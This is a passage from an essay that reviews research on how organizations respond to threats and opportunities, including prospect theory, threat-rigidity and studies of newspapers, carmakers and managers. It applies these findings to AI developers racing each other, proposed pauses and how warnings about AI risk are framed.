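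Lejarraga and Hertwig compare prospect theory with risk-sensitivity theory, which explains risk taking by what a person needs. Someone who must have 20 to stay solvent gains little from a sure 10, so a small chance of 20 may be the sensible choice. Similarly, a developer with six months of cash left might gamble without being biased. Whether an AI company should gamble to avoid coming second would then depend on how much second place is worth to it. A company that can do well as the second-largest supplier has much less reason to gamble than one whose investors will fund only the leader.

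### Losing resources and losing control

Prospect theory and the threat-rigidity thesis seem to give opposite predictions for the same event, including how much people search for solutions. George and colleagues cite Kahneman's earlier suggestion that the prospect of loss speeds up thinking and the search for solutions, which makes unfamiliar options more likely to come up. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, by contrast, expected threatened people to consider fewer options.

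George and colleagues reconcile the theories by distinguishing the potential loss of resources from the potential loss of control. People in the prospect theory experiments knew the odds, whereas the threat-rigidity studies involved chaotic situations in which people could not predict the results of their actions. A finance director who knows that a contract will lapse in June can compare the costs of several responses. A director who does not understand why the company's systems keep failing cannot estimate the odds of any outcome, and is more likely to use an approved procedure.

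George and colleagues state the resulting model's four predictions in terms of conformity, meaning whether an organization copies what respected organizations already do.

| What is at stake | Prospect of loss | Prospect of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Unconventional action | Conventional action |
| Control | Conventional action | Unconventional action |

To illustrate the loss of resources, they describe the University of Wisconsin, which began using written narratives to argue for funds when its state contribution fell, a sharp departure from its usual budgeting. To illustrate the loss of control, they cite pharmacists who responded to challenges to their professional autonomy by keeping to behaviour that their profession approved.

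The managers James March and Zur Shapira interviewed in the 1980s drew the same distinction. They thought that both missing a target and having enough assets to feel in control of the company's future justified taking more risk, but they compared taking risks without control to gambling. Other experiments that George and colleagues review suggest that people bet more readily in areas they think they understand, and that an illusion of control has a similar effect. An AI laboratory that is confident it understands a model might therefore take more risks with it than one that finds the model baffling.

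Organizations do not always know which kind of threat they face, and many events threaten both resources and control. In such cases, George and colleagues expect an organization to respond in two ways at once, with some of its actions being symbolic. An AI company that fears losing both customers and control of its model might speed up its releases while adopting the same safety procedures as its rivals. It would look reckless or rigid depending on whether an observer saw only the releases or only the procedures.

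The model is based on existing studies that were sorted into its four boxes after the fact, and it concerns threats to an organization's legitimacy, meaning its acceptance by regulators, funders and the public. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tests the underlying distinction directly, because Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber measured each theory's dimensions of threat separately. Only threats had the effects they expected, so the evidence supports the column for losses much better than the column for gains, although Chattopadhyay kept both when he later helped write the model.

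Applying the model to AI raises two complications. First, conventional action is safe in George and colleagues' sense because regulators and funders are unlikely to object to it, but it may still be dangerous. If every leading developer releases a new AI model every few months, a developer that copies them is both conforming and racing. Second, George and colleagues accept in a footnote that when the possible loss and the uncertainty are both extremely high, the predictions of prospect theory resemble those of threat-rigidity. Human extinction is the largest loss under discussion, and nobody knows how likely it is. The people who take warnings of extinction most seriously may therefore respond with caution and habit, while those who worry mainly about market share gamble.

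### Two experiments on innovation

In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) found that a threat to a company made people less willing to try something new. They ran two experiments, each with 150 Americans recruited online. Prospect theory alone would predict that a company under threat would be more willing to try something new, because new things are usually riskier.

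They wrote six business scenarios, each set in a different industry. In each one, a change in the law, demand or competition affected a company, and the participant decided whether the company should adopt a particular innovation. Each scenario had one version in which the event threatened the company and another in which it created an opportunity. Each participant saw three threats and three opportunities, selected at random.

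In the first experiment, participants chose to innovate in 65% of the threats and 72% of the opportunities. The gap is small, but chance alone would rarely produce it (p = .026). Before each decision, participants also said whether innovating or not innovating had the more uncertain outcome. They judged innovating more uncertain in 66% of the threats and 74% of the opportunities.

Zürn and colleagues use this difference to reconcile their result with prospect theory. When a company innovates, its future depends on two uncertain things, the event and the innovation. Suppose each contributes 4 units of variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes could spread, so the innovation accounts for half of the total. If a threat is harder to predict than an opportunity and contributes 12 units, the innovation accounts for only a quarter. Innovating then seems less risky by comparison, so people seeking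 risk have less reason to choose it.

This explanation can weaken prospect theory's prediction but cannot easily reverse it. Participants thought innovation was the riskier choice in two-thirds of the threats, so people who sought risk should have innovated more often in those cases. The explanation makes better sense for the remaining third, where doing nothing was the riskier choice. George and colleagues similarly note that doing nothing in the face of a threat can be a way of taking a risk.

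The second experiment tested regret. People tend to regret a failure more when they caused it by acting than when they let it happen, because they can easily imagine what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zürn and colleagues suspected that threats strengthen this tendency. Before each decision, they asked participants how much pride they would feel if the innovation succeeded and how much regret if it failed, on a scale from 1 to 6. They excluded one participant who had misunderstood the questions, leaving 149.

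The gap between threats and opportunities grew, with participants innovating in 58% of the threats and 77% of the opportunities (p < .001). They expected to regret a failed innovation more under threat, but the difference in expected pride was not statistically significant. Those who expected more regret were less likely to innovate. Zürn and colleagues think that asking about regret just before the decision strengthened the effect. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign who was asked.

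Regret explains little of the result, however. In Zürn and colleagues' statistical model, the effect of threat on the decision to innovate shrank by less than 3% after they allowed for regret, from a coefficient of −0.926 to −0.901. They describe regret's role as tentative. The experiment shows fairly clearly that threats made these participants less willing to innovate, but the reason is unclear. Participants also rated how much control they had in each scenario. Those ratings might have tested the distinction between resources and control, but the researchers report no analysis of whether they explained the choices.

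The choices were hypothetical, and most participants probably had little experience running a company. Zürn and colleagues expect professionals to be less willing to innovate in general but see no reason why the difference between threats and opportunities should disappear. Participants also judged innovations that already existed, so the experiments do not cover decisions to fund the development of something new, where a threat to resources might most increase willingness to spend.

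The most important limit of these experiments for the question of framing is that the event changed along with its label. A sensible manager might respond differently to a new law that hurts the company than to one that helps it, without any bias. A company with falling sales may have good reason to save its money. The experiments therefore show how people react to bad news, but not whether they would react differently to the same news described more positively.

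Zürn and colleagues call their results the first experimental evidence that threats cause rigidity. That is true at most for decisions about innovation, since researchers had been running laboratory experiments on threatened groups for decades. Most participants chose to innovate even under threat, so "rigidity" here means that people were less willing to change and a minority chose not to innovate.

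### Why a trailing competitor may gamble

In a race, developers and governments measure themselves against one another, so their reference points keep moving. Suppose a developer trails a rival and believes it will certainly lose a market worth 10 if it finishes its safety tests. If it skips them, it has an even chance of catching up and losing nothing, and an even chance of an accident that loses it 22. Skipping the tests has the larger expected loss, 11 against 10. But prospect theory assigns skipping them a value of about −15.5 and the sure loss a value of about −17.1, so it predicts that the developer will skip them.

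If the same developer were comfortably ahead, it might lose only 1 from a delay, while skipping the tests might bring a 5% chance of losing 20. As in the insurance choice, the theory predicts that the developer will finish its tests. It does so because its lead has changed which option feels like the loss, not because it has become more responsible.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies a similar argument to states. It suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Faced with a choice to "risk omnicide or lose", some might take the gamble. The paper also warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

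Prospect theory supports only part of this argument. Even if racing guaranteed a win apart from a 10% chance of catastrophe, Tversky and Kahneman's formulas predict that officials would race only if they considered catastrophe less than about seven and a half times as bad as defeat. If they simply compared average losses, the threshold would be ten times. The theory predicts more caution here because people overweight a 10% chance.

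The death of everyone is surely more than ten times as bad as coming second in most kinds of competition. An official who accepts the risk must therefore believe that defeat is close to catastrophic, or that the chance of losing control is far below 10%. If advisers tell ministers that a rival's victory would mean permanent domination, defeat seems nearly catastrophic and the gamble looks reasonable. Ministers have much less reason to gamble if they hear that the loser would face a few years of slower growth.

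One experiment suggests that people in a race pay less attention to the size of the danger than either calculation assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels, and did not show that participants' own attitudes to risk affected their choices. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind.

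This is a reason not to apply prospect theory's formulas mechanically, because the theory predicts that people will respond when a risk changes from 10% to 90%. Fear of falling behind fits the idea that a competitor's position becomes the reference point. But in the experiment, the risk fell on the individual player. An AI catastrophe would also harm the rival and everyone else, which might make people more careful or make them feel less responsible.

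Competition may also encourage risk without any sense of loss. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) links rivalry to greater risk taking, physical arousal and promotion focus, which is a focus on what one could achieve more than on what one could lose. If rivalry works this way among AI developers, a hopeful account of winning the race could make them as reckless as a frightening account of losing it.

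### When the same reasoning favours a pause

A state will find it easier to stop racing if it can survive losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to model two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which a state loses the race but remains safe.

A small chance of catastrophe can lead a state to accept a safe loss instead of gambling. Suppose a state that pauses alone takes a safe loss of 10. If it races, it has a 50% chance of winning and losing nothing, a 40% chance of the same safe loss and a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 60. Its average loss is 10 either way. Under prospect theory, the 10% chance of catastrophe gets a weight of about 17%. This makes racing worth −18.9 and pausing −17.1, so the state pauses. The worse it thinks a catastrophe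 would be, the stronger the case for pausing.

The example assumes that the state can stay safe by pausing while its rival continues. If the rival's system could escape control and harm everyone, the state would need the rival to pause too, and whether both will do so depends on the kind of game they are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so promises to pause tend to collapse. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause too, and races only because it fears being left behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma because racing raises the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. For states that accept this argument, evidence that the rival has stopped matters more than further warnings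 about the danger.

A joint pause also changes the reference point. If both states stop, neither is falling behind, and a state that cheats risks its present safety for a possible gain. People usually dislike such bets. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested wanted a possible gain of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100. If the doubts about loss aversion are right, and people do not weigh losses more heavily than gains, a pause gives less protection against cheating. A credible report that the rival has resumed training would remove the remaining protection, since each state would again see itself as the one about to lose.

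## Why threat frees money but hardens routines

Threat-rigidity theory predicts that a threatened organization will fall back on familiar routines, and prospect theory predicts that it will take more risks. Both predictions can hold for the same organization if its leaders take risks with money while its staff keep working in the old way. The management scholar Clark Gilbert described this pattern in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how newspapers responded to the internet.

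Gilbert divided organizational inertia into resource rigidity, a failure to change where an organization puts its money and attention, and routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use those resources. If an AI company doubles its safety budget but still tests each model in the last two weeks before release, it has shifted its resources but kept its routines. Whether the company looks flexible or rigid to an outsider therefore depends on whether they examine its budget or its release calendar.

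### Eight newspapers and the internet

Gilbert studied eight newspapers owned by four companies, using interviews, internal documents and his own observations at the papers. The documents help check the interviews, because managers who know how the internet turned out may remember worrying about it earlier than they did.

Gilbert coded managers' statements about digital publishing as expressing threat or opportunity, the distinction Dutton and Jackson defined in 1987. For example, a publisher who expected websites to take the paper's classified advertisements would be describing a threat, while one who hoped to reach readers beyond the delivery area would be describing an opportunity. Gilbert could then compare how managers saw the internet with what their newspapers did about it.

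Proposals for online publishing stalled for years while newspaper managers felt no threat. Their neglect was understandable, since readers and advertisers were paying for the printed paper and an early website would earn little. Managers could see from hopeful accounts of the internet what they might gain, but not why they should act right away.

Once managers felt threatened, they spent more on the internet, but fewer people decided what the online business should be, and the newspapers experimented less. They also built on what they already had, so the website copied the paper. A website can carry news all day, let readers search old stories, and publish their replies, but a copy of the morning edition uses few of these abilities. Despite the extra spending, the newspapers learned little about what the internet was good for.

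The larger budget may itself have helped harden the routines. A small trial can fail without much harm to anyone's career, but when a company commits a large sum in a hurry, senior managers want to supervise it and ask for a plan they can trust. At a newspaper, the plan they trust most is the one the paper has followed for decades.

Gilbert's study cannot show that the sense of threat caused the spending. The commercial danger from the internet grew in the same years as managers' alarm, so a newspaper might have started spending then however its managers described the situation. The eight newspapers were also in the same industry and period, and those with the same owner may have copied one another.

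### How separate units came to see an opportunity

Some newspapers moved their online business into a separate unit. Gilbert found this more likely when outsiders helped decide how to respond. Staff in the separate units came to see the internet as an opportunity, even though it alarmed their parent company. They had no printed paper to protect, and they did not have to argue for funding, because alarm had already convinced the parent company that the internet deserved it. They were freer to try things that a newspaper would not have done.

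Gilbert returned to the idea in *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006), a detailed study of one newspaper. The study describes how an organization usually ignores an opportunity until it also looks like a threat, but feeling threatened then makes its response rigid. The organization therefore needs alarm to get started and optimism to do the work well, and people find it hard to hold both views in one meeting. Separate subunits let the two frames coexist because neither group has to reconcile its view with the other's.

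A separate unit may lose touch with what the organization does well. *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities*, a study of how six newspapers adapted between 1995 and 2019, treats the internet as a change that brought new ways to distribute and sell news but preserved the papers' core knowledge. At first, the newspapers adopted new methods based on how well they expected them to combine with that knowledge. Journalism was still valuable online, so some of the website copying that Gilbert called routine rigidity may have been sensible reuse. It was hard for managers to tell which routines to keep.

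### What failed to replicate

According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a research digest from a European business school, Gilbert held that a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity. On this view, companies move money only when managers feel threatened, and they always move it when managers do. One company that invested heavily out of optimism would refute the claim that threat is necessary, and one threatened company that failed to invest would refute the claim that it is sufficient.

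In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) tested Gilbert's theory using long-term data on companies in German bookselling, where online shops challenged existing retailers, and in the European mobile phone industry. They found cases the theory could not explain, and concluded that the problem was treating threat and opportunity as two ends of a single scale. They replaced the scale with two dimensions, whether managers expected a loss or a gain and how much control they felt they had, and then built a revised theory from the cases.

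| | Gilbert | König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers expect a loss | This frees money | This frees money only if they feel a moderate level of control |
| Managers expect a gain | This does not free money | This can free money if they feel strong control and consider the change especially relevant |
| Effect on routines | Threat hardens routines while money flows | Loss and low control can harden routines by keeping money away |
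| Separate units | Staff can see an opportunity because funding is secure | Staff form their own identity, which gives them a sense of gain and control |

The result for losses is the most surprising, since it implies that managers who feel either helpless or fully in control won't change their spending. An example suggests one possible reason. Suppose a bookseller expects to lose sales worth 100 to online rivals and can spend 10 on a website. If its managers think the site would save sales worth only 5, they won't build it. If they think it would save 40, they will. But if they are confident that they could build it at any time and still save 40, they can wait, and next year they may feel able to wait again.

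The revised theory also changes the explanation for rigid routines. In Gilbert's newspapers, the sense of threat both released money and hardened routines. König and colleagues found that managers who expected a loss and felt little control could hold money back, which made routines more rigid. For example, a bookseller that hires no programmers will keep selling books over the counter, even if its managers want to sell online. On this account, a lack of money can prevent new routines, though having money doesn't guarantee them.

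König and colleagues partly agree with George and colleagues, who also separated resources from control to reconcile prospect theory with threat-rigidity. But George and colleagues predict that an organization becomes more conventional when it expects to lose control, without singling out a middle level of control. König and colleagues predict that spending rises and then falls as the sense of control increases. A survey that asked only whether managers felt more or less control could miss this pattern, because spending would look similar at both extremes.

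The finding that a gain can free money seems to conflict with Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber's result that opportunities did not affect organizations as expected. But if optimism frees money only where managers also feel strongly in control and think the change is especially relevant, its effect could disappear in an average across many organizations.

IESE Insight, a business school's publication for managers, is more confident about optimism. It argues that a company's response to a new business model starts when its leaders frame the model as an opportunity. Its example is the American bookseller Barnes & Noble, whose chief executive promoted the digital opportunity for years. The company did commit itself, but its e-reader, the Nook, went on to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

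The evidence for the revised theory is still thin. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists König and colleagues' study as the only replication of Gilbert's and records its outcome as mixed. König and colleagues also built their new theory from the companies that exposed the old one's flaws. It should explain those companies well, so it needs to be tested on others.

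Both studies concern what managers perceived, which depends only partly on how someone described the situation to them. ESCP advises managers to use language to create a sense of loss or gain, and to manage how much control their staff feel. This advice is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence. A bookseller's managers may have felt little control because a much larger competitor was taking their customers, and a better speech from the chief executive would not have changed that.

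### Leaders who see both danger and promise

In Gilbert's account, different units hold the threat and opportunity views, but one person can also hold both. Nils Plambeck and Klaus Weber studied this among German chief executives in 2004, when ten countries joined the European Union. For a German manufacturer, enlargement brought new customers and cheaper places to build factories, but also new competitors that paid lower wages.

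*CEO Ambivalence and Responses to Strategic Issues* (2009) draws on two surveys of 104 chief executives, the first asking how they evaluated the European Union's enlargement and the second what their organizations had done in response. Companies were more likely to act, and their actions were broader, more novel and riskier, when the chief executive considered the event both positive and negative and held both opinions strongly. Holding both opinions weakly did not have this effect, so strong ambivalence differed from having no firm view.

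Earlier research on employees facing AI at work found the opposite, with mixed feelings linked to less initiative. The difference may come from how much power people have. An employee with mixed feelings about a new system can seldom change it, so doing little is easiest, whereas a chief executive who sees both a serious danger and a large gain can order measures that address both.

The two surveys relied on the chief executives' own accounts. An executive who sees many sides of an issue may also describe the company's response in more detail, which would make it look broader. Asking about the opinion and the response separately reduces this problem but does not remove it.

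Plambeck and Weber (2010) also found, in *When the Glass is Half-Full and Half-Empty*, that mixed views among 220 chief executives were most common when the company tried both to improve its existing business and to explore new ones, and when the executive felt moderately in control of the company's environment. König and colleagues likewise found that an expected loss frees money when the sense of control is moderate. The two findings may arise because people who feel partly in control can see both how they might fail and what they might do about it, but neither study tested this.

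*Storm Clouds and Silver Linings* examined mixed views in much smaller businesses, using data from 126 real estate brokers who faced new kinds of competitor, such as brokers who charged lower fees. Managers could do nothing, resist, adopt the new model or respond in a way the study calls resilient, which involves seeing both the threat and the opportunity. The data broadly supported the idea that a manager's past experience of risk changes how much the opportunity matters, while a sense of urgency changes how much the threat matters. Two brokers could therefore respond differently to the same discount rival because only one had taken risks before.

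### Incumbents that improve the old technology

Established companies often respond to a new technology by working harder on the one it threatens. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied the whole carburetor industry over twenty years. A carburetor mixes fuel with air in an engine, and electronic fuel injection was replacing it. They found that manufacturers' efforts to innovate, move resources and recombine technologies led to an unexpected burst of improvement, which they call a "last gasp", whereas the threat-rigidity view predicts that manufacturers would cling passively to the old product.

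Furr and Snow covered every company in the industry, so they avoided the common problem of researchers picking the firms with the best stories. Their evidence counts against the claim that threatened companies stop innovating. It fits better with Gilbert's distinction, because a company can put great effort into a carburetor without becoming a different kind of company. Furr and Snow warn that the burst can give an established company false hope, but they add that it may also be good enough to defeat the new technology.

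Their result makes novelty harder to judge. A better carburetor is a new product, but it comes from a familiar line of work. Similarly, an AI company might greatly improve its chatbot's filters after a frightening incident, but it would still be training and selling chatbots in the usual way.

A threatened organization's options also depend on its spare resources, which management researchers call slack. Theoretical work on extreme threats uses both slack and routines to explain why some organizations freeze while others leave the market, grow or lie dormant until the danger passes. A company that looks rigid may simply lack the money to do anything else.

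### Raising the alarm early

Leaders can also use alarm deliberately, before a crisis forces them to act. In one extension of the 1981 threat-rigidity model, this is called an autogenic, or self-generated, crisis. Top managers point to a threat that has not yet done any damage and use it to start changes that the organization would otherwise make too late. The expected result in this model is learning and flexibility, rather than the rigidity that threat normally produces.

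The Korean carmaker Hyundai did something similar. *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning* (Kim, 1998) describes how it advanced in phases by acquiring foreign technology, absorbing it and then improving it. Kim argues that a company learns well if it has prior knowledge and makes an intense effort. Hyundai acquired the knowledge from abroad, and its managers intensified the effort by constructing crises, setting goals the company plainly could not yet reach.

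One possible reason people learn from a constructed crisis is that managers choose the problem and the timing, which they can't do in an ambush or a collapsing market. The staff therefore know what they have to achieve and have time to fail and try again. In König and colleagues' terms, they face a possible loss with at least a moderate sense of control. But Hyundai is a famous success, and a company that wore out its engineers with invented emergencies would be less likely to be studied.

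Early alarm can also damage trust. If employees find that the crisis was exaggerated, they will discount the next warning, even a true one. People who warn about AI face this risk because they often describe harms that have not happened yet. They can avoid it by saying openly that the danger is in the future and explaining what evidence would show it getting closer. Their audience can then see why to prepare, without being misled about when the harm will arrive.

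### A prediction for AI

Gilbert's theory makes the testable prediction that, after an alarm about AI, companies and governments will increase safety spending faster than they change how companies build and release models. It also predicts that the money will pay for familiar safety work, with more testers running the same kinds of test at the same late stage.

Finding that money moves faster than routines change would be weak evidence for the theory, because budgets usually change faster than habits. A board can approve money in an afternoon, while a new release procedure needs the cooperation of engineers, lawyers and sales staff. The theory makes the stronger claim that alarm hardens routines, so a better test would compare an organization's alarmed and calm periods, or an alarmed organization with a similar calm one. If routines change just as slowly in both cases, alarm has not hardened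 them.

The two halves of the prediction also need different evidence. Resources can be measured by the number of safety staff, public funding and the share of computing power a company gives to safety research. A share is more informative than a total because a fast-growing company spends more on almost everything. Evidence about routines includes when testing begins, who can stop a release and whether test results change how the company trains its next model. Companies announce budgets more readily than they describe internal procedures, so a researcher who relied on press releases would tend to find Gilbert's pattern even if it wasn't there.

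A company would count against the prediction if, before spending any more money, it responded to an alarm by giving its testers the power to block a release. So would a company whose alarm led it to test many new methods, with a wide range of people in charge. A government that stayed alarmed for years without funding any safety work would be evidence against Gilbert's view that threat is enough to free money. It would be weaker evidence against König and colleagues if its ministers felt powerless, which is a reason to record how much control leaders say they have before looking at what they spend.

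If König and colleagues are right about the role of control, a warning that AI will probably destroy humanity whatever anyone does should fail to free even money. A warning that the danger is large but that specific work could reduce it is more likely to free money. Reassurance that developers have the danger under control could also keep budgets where they are, because it removes the reason to hurry.

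The theory also predicts that separate units, such as Britain's AI testing institute, will explore more than the departments or companies that fund them. The comparison with newspapers is imperfect, because a newspaper's online unit could succeed by selling its own product even if the printed paper never changed. A safety unit works mainly on models that other people build, so it can explore widely and still make nobody safer if the builders ignore its results. A stronger sign of success than wide exploration alone would be a developer adopting one of the unit's methods in its own training or release process.

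## What changes when only the description changes

People rarely choose a label like "threat" or "opportunity" at random, so it is hard to tell how the label itself affects an organization's response.

### How managers choose a label

Jackson and Dutton showed that managers infer the label from features of the issue. *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* reports a "threat bias", meaning managers were more sensitive to features that suggest a threat than to features that suggest an opportunity. A briefing on AI that gives equal space to new medicines and new pathogens may therefore alarm its readers more than its author intended. According to *Strategic Issues*, the managers also applied different rules to the two labels, which supports König and colleagues' view that threat and opportunity are not two ends of one scale.

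The organization matters as well as the issue. Among the studies in the same review, Thomas and McDaniel (1990) examined 151 chief executives and found that their labels varied with the organization's strategy and how its top management team processed information. Thomas and colleagues (1994) found that executives' personal characteristics made little difference once the researchers accounted for the group and the organization. Denison and colleagues (1996) found that companies' views of foreign investment in the United States varied with their size, their international experience and how well they thought they could handle it. A large AI developer with many lawyers and a start-up with none could therefore label the same safety law differently before hearing any arguments about it.

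National culture affects which features of an issue people notice. Barr and Glynn (2004), in *Cultural variations in strategic issue interpretation*, surveyed 276 American and international respondents. People from cultures that are uncomfortable with uncertainty paid significantly more attention to whether an issue was controllable when judging whether it was a threat or an opportunity. Differences in individualism, masculinity and acceptance of unequal power had no similar effect. If the result applies to officials, a joint warning to several governments could alarm some much more than others, depending on how it describes the chance of keeping AI under control.

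Some people choose a label for its effect on others. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". According to the article, some people who describe AI as a race with China believe it, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. If well-funded lobbyists use the China label most, it will appear on many successful proposals, including some that succeeded more because of the lobbying than the label.

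### Rigid organizations may see more threats

If an organization's structure affects whether it calls AI a threat or an opportunity, rigidity may come before the sense of threat. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 organizations, half of them rigid and half flexible. The rigid ones consult few people and learn little about what they could do, so 80% of them call AI a threat, against 40% of the flexible ones. Even if the label has no effect, the researcher will find that 67% of the organizations that see a threat are rigid (40 of 60), against 25% of those that see an opportunity (10 of 40). The researcher could wrongly conclude that seeing a threat makes organizations rigid.

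Research by Kuvaas (2002), summarized in *Strategic Issues*, makes the assumption in this example plausible. Managers with more information from more varied sources saw issues as more controllable, and a lack of control is part of what makes an issue a threat. But Kuvaas also found that teams better able to process information were more confident and less inclined to look for more data. A capable, optimistic team may therefore also stop searching too early, so researchers can't assume that reverse causation always exaggerates the harm done by threat.

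Randomized experiments can rule out this problem, but studies in which managers labeled real issues themselves, such as the one of defense contractors, cannot. Mittal and Ross (1998) varied participants' mood and described an issue to them as either a threat or an opportunity. The framing changed participants' interpretation of the issue more when they were in a bad mood. If organizations behave similarly, an alarming description of AI will have the most effect where people are already anxious, for instance just after an accident.

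### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, the public's attention would be narrowing in something like the way threat-rigidity theory predicts.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or benefits), while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. Later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within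 ten years and how large its impact would be.

The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the existential headlines changed participants' ratings. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
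|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
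| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not reappear in the larger third study. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't show whether the British half of the second study reacted differently. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

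This is good evidence against the critics' claim about public concern, but weaker evidence about narrowed attention. Hoes and Gilardi listed the harms and asked people to rate them. A person under threat may forget a danger that nobody mentions, yet still rate it as serious when a questionnaire lists it. Respondents could also rate every harm as serious, whereas a minister who spends more on preventing extinction may have less to spend on biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies in the earlier studies, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

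### Which warnings people say would move them to act

People can believe a warning without wanting to do anything about it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time.

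Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented danger to their own lives. Any of these explanations may be true, but the test only ranked the messages and did not examine the reasons for people's preferences.

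The method makes people choose between messages, so a message can come last and still persuade them. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme with the highest score may therefore produce less action than the ranking suggests. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. That gives them an interest in finding a message that works, but also a reason to want an accurate answer.

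### Experiments with legislators and managers

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they sent about 7,300 legislators one of six emails each. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only introduced the think tank. The researchers also varied the subject, which was either economic and technological competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a mistake by facial recognition software.

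The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their article on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% over the basic email. These are relative increases, so if 5 offices in 100 had responded to the basic email, about 6.7 in 100 would have responded to a story. The economic and ethical frames worked equally well.

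Opening a fact sheet or attending a webinar is a way of gathering information, so it relates more closely to the theory than a rating of concern does. Neither story reduced this engagement, but both described something going wrong, so the experiment did not compare alarm with hope. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more with the emails, which suggests that the capacity to absorb information may matter as much as its wording. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more, so framing may be more likely to influence people before they have settled on an approach.

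Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, came closer to comparing a threat with an opportunity. In November 2025 they randomly assigned 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. All three had the same narrator and a similar style. The managers then said whether they would adopt AI or argue for it, and whether they expected to hire or lay off staff.

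The video about lost jobs reduced managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if it had no effect. It also reduced their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations. This combination is surprising because a manager who believes that AI can replace workers might be expected to buy more AI and hire fewer people. Both reductions were larger among managers who had planned to hire. Merritt and colleagues interpret the results as a preference for the status quo, much like the reluctance to innovate under threat that Zürn and colleagues found.

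The productivity video had no significant effect on average, although it increased advocacy among managers whose teams used AI little. One explanation is that most of the managers already believed the video's hopeful message, since more than 70% felt positive about AI and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. This is simpler than explaining the result by Jackson and Dutton's threat bias, which it looks like.

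The two videos also gave different facts, so the managers, like Zürn and colleagues' participants, may have reacted to those facts rather than to the tone. Using less AI might even be a deliberate choice to protect staff. The result shows that bad news about AI can make people more cautious about two decisions at once.

### An arms race or a shared danger

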